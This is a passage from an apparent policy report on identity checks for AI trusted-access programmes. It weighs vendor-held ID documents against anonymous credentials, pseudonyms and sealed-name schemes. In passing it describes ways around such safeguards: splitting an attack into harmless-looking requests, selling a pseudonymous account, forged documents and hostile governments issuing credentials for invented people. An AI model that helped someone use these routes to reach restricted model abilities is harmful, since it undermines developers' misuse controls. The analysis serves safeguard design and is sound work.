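Appeals can also expose identity documents. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a customer-support contractor. Users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic's staff view records on Persona's platform without copying them, which should reduce this risk.

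These cases are not evidence that Persona is careless. Members of Congress wrote to Persona, three other identity companies and IDScan.net to ask about their practices, but they did so in response to IDScan.net's breach.

A government can also demand the records. Anthropic says it shares verification data when the law requires it to answer valid legal process. Such demands let a government trace a customer after an attack, but they could also expose a researcher who has done nothing wrong. Someone who studies police spyware, for instance, may not want a list of people who study it to exist.

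Nobody appears to have measured how many researchers stay away from trusted-access programmes for these reasons. The nearest evidence is that other users object to the checks. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that Discord abandoned a test of Persona after users objected to one of Persona's investors and investigators found some of Persona's front-end code on servers authorised for US government use. Persona denied working with federal agencies. Their objections are weak evidence about security professionals, many of whom already pass background checks at work.

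A developer's false-positive rate counts only people who apply, so it leaves out honest researchers deterred by the document check. If 1,000 such researchers a year avoided the example programme, they would outnumber the 400 it wrongly refuses.

### How an anonymous credential works

An anonymous credential separates the organisation that checks a person's identity from the service that relies on the check. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, sketch such a design for the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents. Suppose that a malware analyst in Riga wants to use it to join an AI developer's programme:

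1. Her national identity office, the issuer, checks who she is. Her app generates a long secret number, the seed, and sends the office a commitment to it, which fixes the number without showing it. The office signs a credential that contains her details and the commitment, and it accepts only one seed from each person.
2. When she signs up with the developer, the app computes a pseudonym from the seed, the developer's web address (the scope) and a counter (the index).
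3. The app sends the developer the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. The statement here is that she holds a valid credential from the issuer, and that the pseudonym comes from the seed inside it.
4. The developer checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the identity office never learns that she uses the service.
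5. If the developer bans her, it puts the pseudonym on a list. When she tries to open another account, her app can only produce the same pseudonym again.

The formula in the second step is

nym = PRF_seed(scope ‖ index)

PRF is a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, though the output looks random to anyone without the seed. The symbol ‖ joins the two inputs. Each developer has a different web address, so each receives an unrelated pseudonym.

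This gives the analyst unlinkability, meaning nobody can connect her pseudonyms to one another or to her name. Mayrhofer and colleagues define it with a game. A service picks two users, Alice and Bob, and receives a new pseudonym from one of them, chosen by a coin toss. It may ask both for as many other pseudonyms as it likes. The scheme is unlinkable if the service, even with the issuer's help, can't guess the new pseudonym's owner correctly much more than half the time.

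Cancelling a credential before it expires (revocation) is harder when the credential is privacy-preserving. An ordinary service looks up a document's serial number on a list of cancelled ones, but showing the same serial number everywhere would link all of a customer's visits. Instead, the issuer can give out credentials that expire within days, or the app can prove in zero knowledge that its credential is not on the list. Both methods only stop new proofs. If the identity office discovers that the analyst enrolled with a forged birth certificate, it can cancel her credential but can't tell the developer which account is hers, so the developer would have to ask every customer for a fresh proof from time to time.

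The limit of one pseudonym per person also has gaps. If the developer lets the counter run from one to three, a banned person has two more accounts. A person with two seeds has twice as many pseudonyms, and a citizen of two countries could probably get a seed from each unless the issuers compare records. Somebody who loses her phone and backup needs a new seed, or she loses all her accounts. If the office replaces lost seeds, a banned user could claim the same loss to get a new one.

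### Systems that exist or are close

In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed personhood credentials, which prove only that the holder is a real person who has not enrolled before. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, already issues a similar credential after scanning a person's irises. An iris scan would catch a dual citizen who enrols twice, but people have to trust the company that scans their eyes.

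Official identity documents will back the EU wallet. Every member state was supposed to provide a wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

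The first wallets will not use anonymous credentials. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) explain in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* that the issuer signs a credential with an ordinary digital signature, which is unique and so works like a serial number. To stop services from linking a person's visits by sharing records, issuers will give each wallet a batch of credentials with different signatures, and the wallet will use each one once. An issuer that kept a record of the batch could still link them. Digital rights groups have warned that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

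Regulation and phone hardware are bigger obstacles than speed. Bormann and Lehmann roughly estimate that a phone could prove in 400 milliseconds that it holds an existing type of credential, with no change for the issuer. But European rules require approved cryptography, which does not yet include these zero-knowledge proofs, and the credential has to be tied to a secure chip in the phone, which supports only one kind of signature. Standards bodies are working on two designs for a second version of the wallet. Germany's plans are more modest. BMI's *Privacy requirements*, a proposal from the interior ministry, includes pseudonyms but not zero-knowledge proofs.

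Several US states issue mobile driving licences, which carry data signed by the state and let the holder show some fields and withhold others. The phone also signs each presentation with a key that stays in its hardware. A forger without the state's key can't make a licence that verifies, so these licences protect against forgery much better than most of the document checks in Homeland Security's tests did. A stolen copy of the record would also be much less useful than a stolen photograph of a card, because a thief would need the phone to present it. But an AI developer that asks for the holder's name still learns it, and a signature repeated across visits can link them. Anthropic doesn't currently accept mobile licences.

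Paying for a model can also identify a customer, since a card has a name on it. Mayrhofer and colleagues point to recent proposals for anonymous rate limits, which let a customer use a service up to a fixed number of times without the service being able to link the uses. *STAR* (2026) proposes a rate limiter that runs in a sealed part of a processor, intended for uses including prepaid services and AI inference on sensitive subjects such as health. With prepayment, a customer could buy 1,000 requests and use them one at a time, and the developer would learn only that somebody had paid for each.

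Credentials that make a customer's requests unlinkable give too much anonymity for a model with its blocks removed. A customer could split an attack into harmless-looking requests, and the developer could not tell that they came from one person. It also could not ban that customer, because it would not know which of the remaining requests were theirs. A trusted-access programme needs a pseudonym that stays the same for all of a customer's requests to one developer.

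Prompts can reveal who a customer is even if the customer uses a stable pseudonym. For example, an analyst who pastes in her employer's code has probably identified her employer. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) addresses this problem and cites earlier research on matching authors across blogs, Twitter and Reddit. The 30 days of retained prompts would therefore remain a privacy risk even if every customer joined under a pseudonym.

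### What pseudonyms keep and what they lose

Of the three jobs of verification, the one pseudonyms do best is stopping banned users from returning. Unlike document checks, they don't require a developer to store faces or accept false matches. Mayrhofer and colleagues mention limiting troll accounts as a possible use.

Pseudonyms also reduce the damage from repeated applications. An applicant with only one pseudonym can't hide earlier attempts, so the developer can count them.

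Credentials that prove only that someone is a real person help less with vetting, because they don't show what she does for a living. An issuer could also sign other facts, such as a testing certificate or a job at a registered laboratory, and the holder could reveal only those. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model runs in a protected environment, reads a person's private but authenticated records, such as emails or bank data, and issues a credential about what it finds. The developer never sees the records. A bug bounty hunter might use such a credential to prove that companies had paid her for reports.

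Breckenridge and colleagues study how users could manipulate their own records to get a misleading credential. A hostile applicant could, for example, arrange payments from a friend's company that look like bounties. Each extra fact in a credential also makes the holder easier to identify, since a small country may have only a few certified testers who have published research on power grids.

The largest loss is in traceability. After an attack, the police could get the pseudonym and any prompts the developer still had, but neither the credential nor its issuer could lead them to a person. They might still have an internet address or a payment record, but a careful attacker would have disguised those. A paid stand-in also has much less to fear from selling a pseudonymous account, because investigators can't find her to question her, although she can sell only one account per service. Her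 phone's secure chip doesn't prevent the sale, because she can complete the proof herself and then hand over the login.

Sanctions screening requires a name to compare with the list. According to Persona, OpenAI decided that asking everyone for a government ID would be excessive and screened users against sanctions lists instead. If users were pseudonymous, the credential issuer would have to do the screening and sign a statement that the holder was not listed on a given date. A European identity office might refuse to certify people against an American list. Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude know-your-customer uses from their design because these require a person's real name. AI developers could not use this design if a law required them to identify their customers.

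Shared exclusion lists, which Feldman and colleagues propose for biology models, would stop working too, because somebody banned by one developer would have a different pseudonym at the next. Developers could fix this by registering a joint scheme as a single service, so that a person has the same pseudonym at all of them. They could then combine what each knows about that person, which is the tracking the pseudonyms were meant to prevent.

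| Task | Documents held by a vendor | Pseudonym | Pseudonym with a sealed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a banned person who returns | Yes, if the developer searches faces | Yes, if each person has one seed | Same as a pseudonym |
| Lead the police to a user | Usually, unless the document was fake | Not from the credential | Yes, if the keyholders agree |
| Check sanctions lists | Yes | Only if the issuer does it | Only if the issuer does it |
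| Share bans between developers | Yes, by name | Only with a joint pseudonym | Only with a joint pseudonym |
| Stop a willing holder from lending access | No | No | No |

A hostile government can defeat both methods by printing passports in invented names or signing credentials for people who don't exist. A passport at least shows the developer a face and a number, so a reviewer might notice that six applicants have the same photograph. A zero-knowledge proof gives the reviewer nothing to compare, so the developer would have to decide which countries' issuers to trust and perhaps limit how many customers it accepts from each.

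### Opening an identity only under set conditions

The last column of the table describes a compromise in which the developer knows a customer's pseudonym and a third party can reveal the name. Supporters can point out that the developer needs the name only after a serious incident, and perhaps a handful of its 20,000 applicants will ever be involved in one.

The simplest version would change little about Anthropic's present arrangement. Persona already holds the images, so Anthropic could give up its routine access and agree that Persona will open a record only if the customer appeals or a court orders it. This would protect customers from curious or careless staff at Anthropic but not from a breach at Persona, and a court could still order Persona to produce everything.

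Feldman and colleagues suggest that universities vouch for biologists. A university that does so could also keep the biologist's name to itself and give the developer only a staff pseudonym. The university already has her name, so this creates no new copy of her passport. But the developer has to trust the university to reveal her name even when doing so may embarrass the university, and a state weapons laboratory would not reveal the names of its staff.

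In another version, the customer's app encrypts her name so that only a designated authority can read it, and proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted name is the one in her credential. The developer stores the encrypted name but can't read it. After an attack, the developer takes it to the authority, which decrypts that one name if the agreed conditions are met. The developer holds no passport scans that could be stolen, but anyone who stole the authority's key could decrypt every name that developers had stored.

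Splitting the key reduces this danger. For example, a court, a privacy regulator and a civil liberties group could each hold a share, with any two shares needed to reveal a name. No single keyholder could then block an investigation or reveal a name alone. If each had a 1% chance a year of losing its share to a thief, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the thefts were independent, a thief would get two shares about once in 3,400 years, compared with once in 100 years for a single keyholder. Real thefts might not be independent if all three used the same software.

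The conditions for revealing a name are harder to settle than the cryptography. A developer would want a name whenever it had strong evidence of an attack, while a privacy regulator might insist on a conviction or at least a warrant. Keyholders in one country would also have to decide how to handle police requests from another. Civil liberties groups may reject the whole idea. An early technical plan for the EU wallet included a "Pseudonym Provider", and epicenter.works' *eIDAS building trust or invading privacy* called for its removal, so that pseudonyms would stay on the user's device and could not be linked to real identities. That objection is reasonable for a wallet that hundreds of millions of people may use to join social networks, but it is less persuasive for a few thousand people who have asked for help with writing exploits and can decline the tier if they dislike the terms.

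The case for anonymity is therefore stronger in some tiers than in others. In a low tier that unlocks little, verification is probably useful mainly because it makes bans last, and a plain pseudonym would do the same for researchers who won't show a passport. Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized tiers admit only organisations, which have to name their testing teams, so there is little room for anonymity there. A sealed name would suit the tiers in between, where individuals get abilities that could do serious harm, because the user could still be traced. But it would deter hostile applicants only if they believed the keyholders would unseal it, and no AI developer has yet tried such a scheme.
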